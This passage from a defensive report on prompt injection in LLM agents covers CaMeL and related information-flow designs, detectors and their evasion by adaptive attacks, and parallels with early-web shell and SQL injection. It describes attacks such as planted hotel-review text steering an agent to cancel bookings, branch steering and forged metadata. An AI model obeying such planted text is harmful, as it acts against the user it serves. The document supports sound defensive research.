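Even a careful reviewer may eventually approve a harmful request if an attacker keeps trying. If the reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests, independently each time, the chance that at least one gets through is 52% after seven requests and 93% after 25. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, approval without a monitor let severe actions through in every attack, or in 92.6% of attacks if the reviewer never tired. They suggest a fixed limit on requests per session, after which the framework refuses automatically. Requiring approval for severe actions gave no extra protection when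 their strictest monitor was in place, because it already blocked those actions. Requiring approval for minor actions after the agent had read untrusted text cut unauthorised actions from 23.1% of attacks to 8.7%, with 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. No people took part, so these results depend on the assumptions made about the reviewer.

### The privilege-drop rule

Even with all these limits, text that the agent reads can still cause it to act with Ana's authority. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, and Baibhav Bista. Once a model has read someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that reads email from strangers should therefore have only tools that a stranger could be trusted with.

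If the prompt contains text from several parties, the natural extension is to keep only the permissions they all share:

permissions of the agent = permissions(party 1) ∩ permissions(party 2) ∩ …

Ana may cancel her own bookings, and the owner of Hotel Rivoli may edit the hotel's listing. An assistant that has read both Ana's request and the listing may make only the changes that both people are permitted to make. They have no permissions in common, so the assistant may answer Ana but may not change anything.

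Applied this way, the rule makes a confused deputy harmless, because the deputy has no authority to misuse. It would also rule out most useful assistants, since an assistant has to read an email before answering it. The practical solution is to separate the part of the system that reads from the part that acts.

### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* collects six ways to make that separation. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

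| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice only through the user's own request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Distort the answer about their own document |
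| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing outside text; a second reads it but has no tools | Distort the values that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Distort values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's text once it has become a fixed request | Influence which request the system makes |

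For a booking assistant, the paper suggests that a model without tools rate each hotel separately. A dishonest owner can then inflate their own hotel's rating, but cannot lower a competitor's or add a step to the plan. The paper reasons through ten applications in this way, without running experiments, and advises developers to combine patterns.

### CaMeL step by step

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to send her booking details to the contact address in Hotel Rivoli's listing.

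1. **Plan.** A privileged model sees Ana's request but not the listing. It writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python:

```python
listing = get_listing("Hotel Rivoli")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the contact address", listing)
booking = get_booking(101)
send_email(to=address, body=booking)
```

2. **Run.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
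3. **Extract.** On the second line, a quarantined model reads the listing and returns an address. This model has no tools. Planted text can make it return the wrong address but cannot add a line to the program.
4. **Record.** The interpreter attaches a record to every value, stating where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the listing, so its record marks it as untrusted. Ana's booking may go to Ana and to Hotel Rivoli's registered address.
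5. **Check.** Before each call, a policy written in Python examines the tool, the arguments and their records. For `send_email`, the policy might require that every recipient be allowed to read the body. If the listing supplied a stranger's address, the policy blocks the call.

The fixed plan protects the choice of actions, and the records protect the data those actions use. With only the plan, the agent would have sent Ana's booking to the stranger, because the plan included `send_email` from the start.

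*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports 2025 results in which CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without the defence, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated side channels that let an attacker learn something about private data from how the program behaves.

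The guarantee depends on correct records and policies. If Ana pastes a stranger's text into her request, CaMeL treats it as hers. A policy that allows any recipient does not restrict where data is sent. A summary of the listing can be false even if the policies permit every call in the plan.

### Successors in 2026

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. It translates the program into a model with a finite number of states, then tests every path against rules such as

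always: cancelled(booking) ⇒ confirmed(booking).

If a path through the program cancels a booking without confirmation, the checker returns that path, and the planner can revise the program. The checker allows for each loop running any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans. Nikolaou and colleagues keep CaMeL's own checks for facts that appear only while the program runs.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before each action, which CaMeL's planner is not allowed to do. The paper's planner instead writes a program in advance, with a branch for each state it can foresee, such as a cookie notice. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans.

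According to the abstract, this design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, and counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the share completed was 28%. The design is also vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, in which misleading content on the screen sends the program down a branch it already contains. They tried two extra defences against it, and attacks got past both.

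Other designs do not use a fixed plan. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), keeps untrusted text in hidden variables but lets the agent open one if necessary. After that, the framework treats the agent's decisions as untrusted and restricts its tools, much as the privilege-drop rule requires. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each call against permissions derived from the user's authenticated request, with limits on resource, arguments, budget and time. Text that the model generates cannot create or widen a permission. *SPILLWAY* (2026) takes the permitted destinations from the user's task and from typed, read-only tool results. It also mentions an attack that forges metadata inside untrusted text, which beat most of the defences tested but not CaMeL's strict policy.

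### Where records of origin fall short

Tracking the origin of data is harder in an agent than in a conventional program. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies three difficulties. A model can paraphrase a source until no words match. A source can determine which tool the model calls without appearing in the call's arguments. An agent can also save text to memory in one session and use it in another, after the record of its origin has been lost.

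Their tool, NeuroTaint, searches an agent's logs afterwards for all three. One of its methods replaces the suspect text with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still have made the call. On 400 scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves, NeuroTaint scored 0.93 on a measure that penalises both missed flows and false alarms, and FIDES scored 0.52.

The scores measure how well each tool traces a source to its effect, which FIDES is not designed to do. A strict FIDES policy blocks any consequential call once the agent has read untrusted text, so it does not have to identify the sentence responsible. The memory problem is more serious for FIDES because a missing record can make untrusted text look trusted. A framework should therefore store each record with the data it describes and treat data without a record as untrusted.

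### Training and detectors

Developers can also mark untrusted text in the prompt, run a detector that looks for injections, or train a model to ignore planted instructions. These measures make hostile output less likely but do not limit what it can do, and their effect varies from model to model. In the Qwen tests, a warning in the prompt lowered the share of attacks the larger model obeyed from 86% to 55%, but barely changed the smaller model's 67%. Marking the text and adding a detector brought the two models' rates down to 0% and 12%, though the attacks were not adapted to these defences.

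A detector's published score can mislead. Attention Tracker scored a perfect 1.00 on a standard measure of how well a detector separates attacks from harmless text, but that measure does not fix the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm. On a different test, Attention Tracker missed 69% of attacks, and a simple adaptive attack raised the miss rate to 100%.

Deterministic limits have had far less adaptive testing than detectors. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports one small trial of Progent, which applies privilege rules to each tool call. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind did no better, at 2.6%. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the trial used one attack template and a weak model.

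Both kinds of defence are worth having. Only training and detectors help against harms that no rule describes, such as a misleading summary, and because 2026 models have low attack rates, fewer hostile calls reach the wrapper. But when Aljumaily and colleagues added a detector and text marking to their strictest monitor in simulation, the fully hostile model succeeded exactly as often as it had without them, and the agent completed about 5% fewer ordinary tasks.

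### The cost in completed tasks

A common objection to strict limits is that they make an agent too restricted to be useful. CaMeL's loss of seven points on AgentDojo is weak evidence against this, because AgentDojo is an easy test for a fixed plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. It introduces 60 tasks that all require such a change and all include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a website's request to log in before paying. The table gives the paper's results with GPT-4o, except in the last row.

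| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Marking untrusted text | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard2 detector | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard detector | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Progent | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT, a plan with a checker for changes | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, a specially trained model | 55% | 53% | 9% |

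CaMeL completed no tasks, so its perfect security score here means little. Progent completed 25% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, less than half the rate without a defence. Some detectors were just as restrictive as CaMeL and Progent because they could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Meta SecAlign had the best balance of security and task completion, but its 9% attack success rate is too high for an agent that can spend money.

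The objection therefore holds for open-ended tasks under a fixed plan. Li and colleagues also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation. This made the runs comparable, but asking is the obvious way for a restricted agent to continue.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison is unfair for a related reason. It sets a restricted agent that gets no human help against an unrestricted one whose actions nobody checks. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask for approval before consequential actions. The researchers counted how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without asking, and how many approvals it needed in total on the tasks it completed. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

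| Agent | Tasks completed without asking | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48 |
| Same agent with records of origin | 35.5% | 32 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 19 |
| Prudentia, built on FIDES | 59.1% | about 17 |

By this measure, strict limits make an agent more independent, because it doesn't have to ask the user when a policy already proves that an action is safe. Prudentia improves on FIDES by telling the model what the policies are, so that it can plan around them. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action. If Ana receives an email listing ten changes to her bookings, she can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions, but if she misses a malicious line, it can influence all ten. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user always decides correctly.

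*PACE* also reports a drop of at most three points in completed tasks across eight benchmarks. None of the 30 attacks in a small adaptive test succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. The researchers proved their guarantee for a version that never reverses a block on unsafe data flow and rechecks each call it changes. However, they tested a version that can restore some blocked calls and repair others without a second check, so the three-point figure does not show how much the version with the guarantee would reduce task completion.

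## Injection on the early web and how far its remedies carry over

Argument checks, allowlists and sandboxes are older than language models. Web developers in the 1990s had to pass untrusted text to shells and databases, and they tried several remedies before settling on parameterised queries, which fully protect some agent tools but don't help with others.

### phf and the shell

Early web servers could not search a directory or a database by themselves. They handed the contents of a web form to a separate program through the Common Gateway Interface (CGI) and sent the program's output back as a page. One of these CGI programs, phf, looked people up in a phone directory. CERT/CC's *phf CGI Script fails to guard against newline characters* (2001) prints its source code, which does much the same job as an agent's wrapper:

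1. It starts a string of text with the name of the directory program, `ph`.
2. It passes the visitor's input through a function that puts a backslash before any character on a list of special shell characters.
3. It adds the result to the string.
4. It gives the whole string to a shell, which runs it.

The list left out the newline character, which also separates commands, so a visitor could run programs on the server with the web server's permissions. The fix kept the list and added the newline to it.

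In March 1996, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC, 1996) reprinted an Australian advisory on the flaw. The faulty function came in example code shipped with the NCSA and Apache web servers, which together had about 56% of the market that May, according to *More dangers of spiders* (dws, 1996). That share indicates how widely the code may have spread, but not how many sites were vulnerable, since a site could remove phf. However, Gottfrid (1996), in *Re*, told a web security mailing list that many people did not realise they were running it. NASA's incident response team later found an identical copy of the function in the server's own code.

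The advisory offered a patched function but said it was safer to avoid calling the shell at all. The 2001 note recommended allowing only characters a program can certainly handle, instead of filtering out bad ones. Thirty years later, MS-Agent's command filter repeated phf's mistake of trying to block bad input.

### Taint mode in Perl

Perl, a common language for CGI programs, has a taint mode that marks data from outside the program as tainted. Perl stops with an error if that data is about to reach a shell or a command that changes files, directories or processes, so the protection doesn't depend on a list of bad characters. Nearly any expression that contains a tainted value produces a tainted result. Perl's security documentation strongly suggests using this mode for CGI scripts.

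In Perl's taint mode, a programmer normally clears the taint mark from a value by matching the value against a text pattern and keeping the part that matched. Perl requires this check but does not test whether the pattern is safe, so a pattern that accepts any text also clears the mark.

Perl's taint mode also treats a string as clean when a program uses a tainted value only to choose between two fixed strings. That is reasonable for a CGI script, because the programmer wrote both strings. In an agent, the choice itself can cause harm. A hotel review might lead the model to pick the tool that cancels bookings instead of the one that lists them, even though the developer wrote both tool names.

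According to its documentation, taint mode is meant for programs whose author is trustworthy but whose users may not be. For a program by an untrusted author, the documentation recommends a separate module that runs the code in a restricted compartment. Code written by a model that has read outside text belongs in such a compartment, because checking the values a program handles does not make the program trustworthy.

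### From shell commands to database queries

Perl's documented checks cover shells, files and processes but not database queries. The first public discussion of SQL injection appeared in the hacker magazine Phrack in December 1998. Kerner (2013), in *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?*, credits it to Jeff Forristal, who wrote under the name rain.forest.puppy.

*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) explained that Microsoft's SQL Server accepted several statements in one piece of text. If a web page pasted a visitor's input into a query, the visitor could add a statement. A colleague of rain.forest.puppy had reported this to Microsoft, which, according to the article, replied that it was not a problem.

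One of Microsoft's page formats already doubled each single quote in a visitor's input, so that SQL would read it as part of the text and not as the end of it. This protected names but not numbers, because numbers in SQL aren't enclosed in quotes. The article, which was the first public account of the flaw, advised programmers to double the quotes in text and check that numbers were numbers. It said the best approach was to call a procedure stored in the database and pass the visitor's values as parameters, which later became the standard remedy.

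Fourteen months later, in *How I hacked PacketStorm*, a post on the Bugtraq mailing list, rain forest puppy (2000) described using such a flaw to become an administrator of a security site's discussion forum. According to the post, programmers knew to keep user data out of `system()`, which runs shell commands, but many did not know how someone could alter an SQL query. These programmers had learned that one function was dangerous but did not recognise the same fault wherever else a program builds text for an interpreter.

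The forum's programmers escaped nearly every text field in a user's profile but left four fields, including the number of posts per page, unchecked. A value in one of these could add a second change to the same update, such as a change to the user's own status. Database permissions helped a little by preventing the forum's account from deleting tables, but the account had to be able to update profiles, so it could still make these changes.

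The post recommended passing every piece of incoming data through one of three functions, for text, numbers or table names. That works only if the programmer chooses the right function every time. The function for table names also only removed unexpected characters, so a visitor could still name a different table, which an allowlist of tables would have prevented.

### Why PHP withdrew magic quotes

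PHP, a language made for web pages, tried to make that choice for programmers. Its magic quotes feature put a backslash before quotation marks, backslashes and null characters in all form, URL and cookie data before the program received it. PHP's *What are Magic Quotes* says the feature was on by default. It was meant to help prevent SQL injection, and PHP's manual says it made some beginners' code safer without their knowing.

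But PHP added the backslashes regardless of where the data would go. If Ana typed "L'Aquila" into a booking form, the program received `L\'Aquila`. That might suit a database query, but a confirmation email would show the backslash, a nuisance the PHP manual acknowledges. As thePHP.cc points out, a program had to remove PHP's backslashes before it could escape the name correctly for a web page or an email. The feature also didn't protect numbers, and by default it didn't escape text the program read back from its own database.

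Programs nonetheless came to depend on magic quotes. A 2008 entry in GCVE describes an SQL injection flaw in a tutorial program that existed only when magic quotes were off, so the program's security depended on a server setting. Convissor (2011) warned in *Magic Quotes in PHP, the Finalé* that people were relying on the feature unknowingly, and that turning it off without a warning would open security holes. PHP removed the feature in version 5.4.

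Cleaning text before it enters an agent's prompt has the same weakness as PHP's automatic input escaping, because it happens before the program knows where the text will be used. A model also writes new text, whereas PHP passed the escaped characters on to the query, so removing quotation marks from a hotel review does not keep them out of the agent's next tool call. Any escaping has to happen at the sink, where the wrapper knows which interpreter will read the value.

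### How a parameterised query fixes the structure

A parameterised query needs no escaping in the program. The hotel agent's search could use one like this:

```python
db.execute(
    "SELECT hotel, price FROM hotels WHERE city = ?",
    (city,),
)
```

With a prepared statement, the usual form, the database receives the query and the value separately:

1. The program sends the statement with a placeholder, `?`, where the city will go.
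2. The database parses the statement. It now has a fixed structure, a comparison between the `city` column and one value that has not arrived.
3. The program sends the value.
4. The database compares the value with the stored cities, character by character. It never parses the value as SQL.

By the time "L'Aquila" arrives, there is no quotation for its apostrophe to close. The search finds the hotels in L'Aquila, and the name stays unchanged for any later email. In symbols, for every value *v*,

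structure(query, *v*) = structure(query).

This guarantee is why the parameterised query succeeded where the other remedies fell short. phf's filter had to list every character with a special meaning, and magic quotes had to suit every place the data might go. The parameterised query works without predicting what the value will contain. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, prefers it to input sanitising, which it calls brittle and hard to enforce at scale. The alert dates the arrival of prepared statements in MySQL, a widely used database, to 2004.

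The guarantee covers only values sent through a placeholder. A placeholder cannot stand for a table or column name, so those still need an allowlist. A stored procedure that pastes its parameters into new SQL is open to injection again. Some database libraries imitate placeholders by escaping values and inserting them into the query text, so the protection is only as good as the escaping.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

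In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's case against treating prompt injection as another form of SQL injection. It has four steps:

1. SQL injection happens when a system handles data as an instruction.
2. A database processes instructions and data differently, so a remedy can enforce the separation. With a parameterised query, the database cannot take the input for an instruction, whatever the input is.
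3. A language model has no such difference to enforce.
4. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete remedy of the kind SQL injection has.

To support the second step, David C points to some ARM processors that tag each area of memory with its purpose and enforce the tags. This addresses the root of the problem by separating data from instructions. He warns against filtering for known attack phrases, a measure that only makes prompt injection harder, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. The filter in phf missed a character even though it had only a small set to cover.

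The third step matters most, and it is true of current models. The conclusion, worded as "may never", is suitably cautious and would not apply to a future model whose design kept the two apart.

### Where the old remedy still works

David C's argument is about text going into a model. In an agent, the model's output also goes to a sink, which is often an ordinary database, shell or Python interpreter. The second step of the argument applies there. If the wrapper sends the model's output to a database as a parameter, the database will not treat it as an instruction, just as it would not treat a visitor's input sent that way as one.

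An injection through the wrapper needs two things to happen, so its probability is

P(hostile value arrives) × P(value changes the structure, given that it arrives).

David C argues that developers may never reduce the first factor to zero. A parameterised query reduces the second to zero, so the product is zero even if the attacker controls every value the model returns. Repeated attempts therefore do not help the attacker, whereas they do help against a model that resists 99% of attacks.

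How far this reply holds depends on what the developer lets the model decide. It is right when the model fills a slot in a fixed template, and the comparison with SQL injection is useful there. The flaws in Semantic Kernel's hotel filter and Anthropic's Git server were ordinary faults that could be fully fixed in ordinary ways. David C does not deny this in the NCSC's article, though a developer could misread it that way. The repair protects only the template's structure, so an attacker could still make the agent search for the wrong city.

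David C is right that the remedy does not carry over when the model writes the whole query or program, because there is no fixed structure to protect. The older practice of running untrusted programs in a Perl compartment does apply, as do its modern equivalents, a sandbox and a restricted database account.

David C's argument is strongest when a well-formed, permitted tool call serves the wrong person. If a hotel review leads the agent to cancel Ana's booking, the wrapper can bind the booking number as a parameter and the cancellation will still go through. Cross-site request forgery is a similar problem on the web, in which an attacker tricks someone's browser into sending a valid request that the person never intended. Websites commonly defend against it by putting a secret token in their own forms, which shows that a request came from the site's page.

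A token of that kind does not help if the agent holds it, because the agent would attach it both to Ana's request and to one prompted by the review. The token has to stay on a confirmation screen that the model cannot operate. Designs such as CaMeL instead keep the review away from the model that plans the actions.

The two sides mostly agree on what developers should build. David C wants safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, and he tells developers to judge an attack's impact as if the attacker had direct access to the tools. A parameterised query is one of the few safeguards that completely removes part of that impact.

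### How common SQL injection is now

David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and that the flaw is "now rarely seen in websites" after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He fears a similar wave of prompt injection attacks.

The 2024 alert from CISA and the FBI seems to contradict him, since it calls SQL injection "still a prevalent class of vulnerability". The agencies were responding to a campaign that exploited such a flaw in a commercial file-transfer product. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites the security company Emsisoft's count of 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people affected. One flaw in a product that thousands of organisations use can do that much harm even if SQL injection is rare among websites.

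Current rankings also differ, because they measure different things. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), from a non-profit security group, draws mainly on tests of more than 2.8 million applications. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks types of fault by the number and severity of their CVE entries. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) applies the same scoring to 182 flaws that attackers have exploited.

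| Ranking | SQL injection | Shell command injection |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, tested applications | Part of "Injection", 5th, down from 3rd | Part of "Injection" |
| MITRE, all CVE entries | 2nd, up from 3rd | 9th |
| MITRE, exploited flaws only | Not in the top ten | 1st |

The category OWASP ranks fifth combines 38 types of fault, so its rank is weak evidence about SQL injection alone. OWASP also describes SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact, which supports David C's claim about websites, although it gives no rate. According to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), written by a penetration tester, SQL injection is infrequent because most applications now use a framework to reach the database, and introducing the flaw "almost requires additional effort".

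By contrast, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports almost 1,000 more CVE entries for SQL injection than the year before, and new ones were still appearing in GCVE in October 2026. But the total number of CVE entries also grew, and the catalogue mostly covers software that people distribute, not websites built for one company. The count can therefore rise while the share of websites with the flaw falls. MITRE also notes that scanning tools find some types of fault more easily than others, which may partly explain why SQL injection ranks high among reported flaws but much lower among exploited ones.

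SQL injection is therefore fairly rare in websites built on modern frameworks, but not in software in general. Agent frameworks do not automatically benefit, because a wrapper that pastes a model's output into its own query text bypasses the database libraries that made the flaw rare. Shell command injection, the flaw in phf, tops the list of flaws that attackers exploit.

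## Defaults, disclosure and patching compared with the early web

Parameterised queries existed for years before most websites used them. The protection a known remedy gives also depends on the software's default settings, who accepts responsibility for a flaw, and how soon operators install the fix. Agent developers can draw on far more shared knowledge than the first web programmers could. Several frameworks have still repeated the web's mistakes with default settings, and attackers now leave developers less time to correct them.

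### Default settings

PHP's best-known insecure default was register_globals, which turned each value in a web request into a program variable of the same name. Suppose the hotel's booking page sets a variable called `is_staff` to true after a staff member logs in, and shows every booking when that variable is true. If the programmer forgot to set it to false at the start, a visitor could make it true by sending a field named `is_staff`. PHP switched register_globals off by default in version 4.2.0, in 2002, and removed it ten years later in version 5.4. That version also removed magic quotes.

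The PHP manual correctly stated that register_globals was not a vulnerability in itself, since the harm came from programs that used variables without setting them first. Turning the setting off by default protected those programs without relying on every programmer to remember to set their variables.

Two agent frameworks shipped without requiring a login. Langflow, a visual builder for agents that people run on their own servers, "ships with login disabled by default", according to Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular (quoted in The Stack, 2026). PraisonAI included an older server program with authentication switched off in the code. Clark (2026) explains in *CVE-2026-44338* that anyone who could reach this server could list its agents and start the workflow its owner had set up. The server ignored the text of the request, so a stranger could not choose what the workflow did, but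 could run it repeatedly at the owner's expense. The sample deployment file also opened the server to outside connections with the login off. PraisonAI's newer server accepts only local connections by default.

In one respect, Langflow's default is more dangerous than PHP's was. PHP's default put a program at risk only if its author had also mishandled a variable. Censys' *May 7 Advisory* (2025) describes running user-supplied Python code as a core feature of Langflow, so a stranger who reaches a server that requires no login may be able to run code on it even if the owner has made no other mistake.

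Other maintainers have corrected defaults faster than PHP did. LangChain restricted its object loader in the release that fixed the first flaw in it, although the change broke some applications. Open WebUI withholds permission to write Python tools until an administrator grants it. Langflow (2026) added a setting in version 1.9 that blocks custom Python components, but administrators have to apply it themselves. These cases do not establish which field has done better overall, because no comparable survey shows what share of early web software or of today's agent frameworks shipped with unsafe defaults.

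### What security policies leave to developers

A framework's maintainers cannot know which database a developer will connect or whose email an agent will read, so their security policies divide the work of securing an agent between maintainers and developers.

| Framework | What the developer must handle | What the maintainers accept as their own |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Permissions, sandboxing, their own code and any insecure settings they choose | Flaws in default behaviour and in common configurations |
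| LlamaIndex, as of early 2025 | The security of tools, and precautions when using experimental code | Flaws in the core package and most integrations |
| Semantic Kernel | Treating every parameter the model can influence as hostile | The two flaws that Microsoft fixed in 2026 |

In its documentation, LangChain tells developers to assume that a model may use its credentials in any way those credentials permit. For example, if a database account can delete data, the developer should assume the model may delete it. LangChain suggests read-only accounts, access limited to a single directory, and containers, preferably in combination. This advice is consistent with the findings of the experiments on database agents.

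Under LangChain's reporting rules, prompt injection counts as a vulnerability only when it is used to exploit a flaw in the framework's own code. LangChain says its frameworks are not meant to stop a model from being manipulated. It would therefore accept a report of a wrapper that inserts a city name into a Python template, but not a report that a hotel review caused the model to search for the wrong city. The distinction is reasonable because the maintainers can fix the template but not the model.

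The rules also exclude examples, templates and starter projects, which is harder to defend. The faulty function in phf came from example code, and people still copy examples. PraisonAI, by contrast, accepted responsibility for the unsafe calculator in its sample server.

LangChain's programme also excludes deprecated features, which now include the math chain that ran model output as code. The programme would not accept reports of new flaws in that chain, even while applications continued to use it, though LangChain may still fix them.

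Semantic Kernel's repository has long included Microsoft's standard instructions for reporting flaws privately, which do not divide responsibility between the framework and the developer. The table entry comes from the advice Microsoft published with its 2026 fixes.

### LlamaIndex's experimental package

LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to a company's data, is an example of a framework whose policy relies on a warning. Its experimental package can answer questions about a table by having a model write Python and passing the code to the functions `safe_eval` and `safe_exec`. These functions reject code that uses libraries outside an allowlist.

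HiddenLayer's *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024) found that the allowlist was too coarse because it permitted all of pandas, including functions that read and write files and one that loads a file format that can run code. Text planted in a table could lead the model to write an expression that called these functions. The fix for this kind of flaw is to allow individual functions instead of entire libraries, or to run the code in a sandbox.

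HiddenLayer reported the problem in June 2024. LlamaIndex replied the same day that experimental code was exempt from CVE entries because its risks were already known and the documentation warned about them. AddSearch's *Security Policy*, a copy of LlamaIndex's policy that its owner archived in March 2025, also excludes experimental code from bounties and says that code with a security notice will probably not qualify either.

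A warning reaches the developer who reads it, but not someone running an application that a colleague built on the package. CVE entries do reach such people, because companies check their software with scanners that rely on those entries. The names of the two functions also make the warning less effective.

Researchers were still reporting the fault eighteen months after HiddenLayer did. LlamaIndex's page on the bounty site huntr, *run-llama / llama_index*, lists two reports about `safe_exec` dated 31 December 2025, and huntr closed at least one as a duplicate. These reports suggest that the exemption had not settled the matter for people who found the fault independently, though they do not prove that the latest version was still unsafe.

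### Shared knowledge and repeated faults

The first web programmers had few places to learn about injection. CERT/CC published advisories on individual programs, and a hacker magazine published the first description of SQL injection. The CVE catalogue began in 1999. OWASP began in 2001, about five years after the advisory on phf, and published its first Top Ten list in 2003.

Agent developers had all of this from the start, and new guidance arrived quickly. OWASP published a list of risks for LLM applications in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Its second item was insecure output handling, which means passing model output to other components without checking it. In December 2025, OWASP added a separate list for agentic applications, whose risks include tool misuse and unexpected code execution. The MCP specification has required servers to validate all tool inputs since its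 first version in November 2024, and later versions came with a security guide that covers the confused deputy problem.

Some agent developers have also paid outsiders to find flaws, which was rare on the early web. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* offered bounties in February 2026 for flaws in its widely used open-source packages. By December, LangChain had received 190 reports, accepted 25 and paid $13,250 in total, and the open-source programme no longer offered payment. Most of the reports therefore took up reviewers' time without being accepted.

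Ignorance only partly explains why known faults recurred despite so much guidance, because in several cases the developers clearly knew of the danger. Semantic Kernel's developers had put a validator in front of their evaluator, LlamaIndex's had restricted the libraries, and MS-Agent's had written a command filter, but all three defences failed. Anthropic wrote the MCP specification, yet its own Git server passed unchecked arguments to Git's command line until December 2025. Few projects appear to test their defences against an attacker, since only 8 of the 157 that Dai and colleagues examined had prompt injection or similar tests.

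Other explanations are plausible but rest on opinion. Sherlock blames projects that develop too quickly, maintainers who handle security reports poorly, and users who put servers online and never secure them. Programmers may also distrust web forms by habit but treat a model's reply as output from their own system. Nobody appears to have tested either explanation, for example by comparing agent frameworks with other new software of similar size and age.

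This comparison is necessary because the published flaws cannot show that agent developers repeat old mistakes more often than other programmers. Researchers have found many flaws in agent frameworks because they have searched them intensively. Developers of ordinary software also repeat old mistakes, which is why new CVE entries for SQL injection keep appearing.

### Twenty hours in March 2026

Langflow lets its users publish a workflow that anyone can start without logging in. The code for starting a public workflow also accepted a replacement workflow in the request (GCVE, 2026). The replacement could contain Python code, which the server passed to `exec` with no sandbox. The flaw, CVE-2026-33017, let an attacker take control of the server with a single request, without logging in.

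A year earlier, Langflow had fixed a similar vulnerability, CVE-2025-3248, which let people run code through a different part of the server without logging in. The fix added a login check to that part, but the second route to code execution remained open.

The security company Sysdig set up decoy servers with vulnerable copies of Langflow within hours of the advisory. The first three times in the table come from Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026).

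| Time (UTC), 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March, 20:05 | GitHub publishes the advisory |
| 18 March, 16:04 | First attack on a decoy server |
| 18 March, 20:55 | An attacker starts collecting passwords and keys |
| 25 March | The US agency CISA lists the flaw as exploited and sets federal agencies a deadline of 8 April |
| 26 March | Researchers show that the release reported as fixed is still vulnerable |
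| 13 April | Langflow announces version 1.9, which contains the fix |

The first attack came 19 hours and 59 minutes after the advisory. No exploit code was public on GitHub yet, so Sysdig concludes that attackers worked from the advisory, which named the vulnerable endpoint and described how the flaw worked. Over 48 hours, six IP addresses attacked the decoys. Four sent identical code and probably belonged to one operator. The other two shared a server for receiving stolen data, so there may have been only two groups behind the attacks.

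The PraisonAI case was faster and milder. GitHub published the advisory on the missing login at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026. Three hours and 44 minutes later, a scanner that identified itself as a CVE detector requested the list of agents from an exposed server. Clark, who leads threat research at Sysdig, calls this rapid exploitation, but the scanner only checked whether the flaw was present and never started a workflow. It also tried addresses belonging to many other products, so adding PraisonAI to its list probably took little work.

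Neither attack involved a language model. The attackers sent ordinary web requests to servers that should have required a login or ignored the code they received. The timings therefore show how quickly attackers reach an agent framework that is open to the internet. No comparable timings exist for flaws that require steering a model, such as the one in Semantic Kernel's search filter.

### Ten years and twenty hours measure different things

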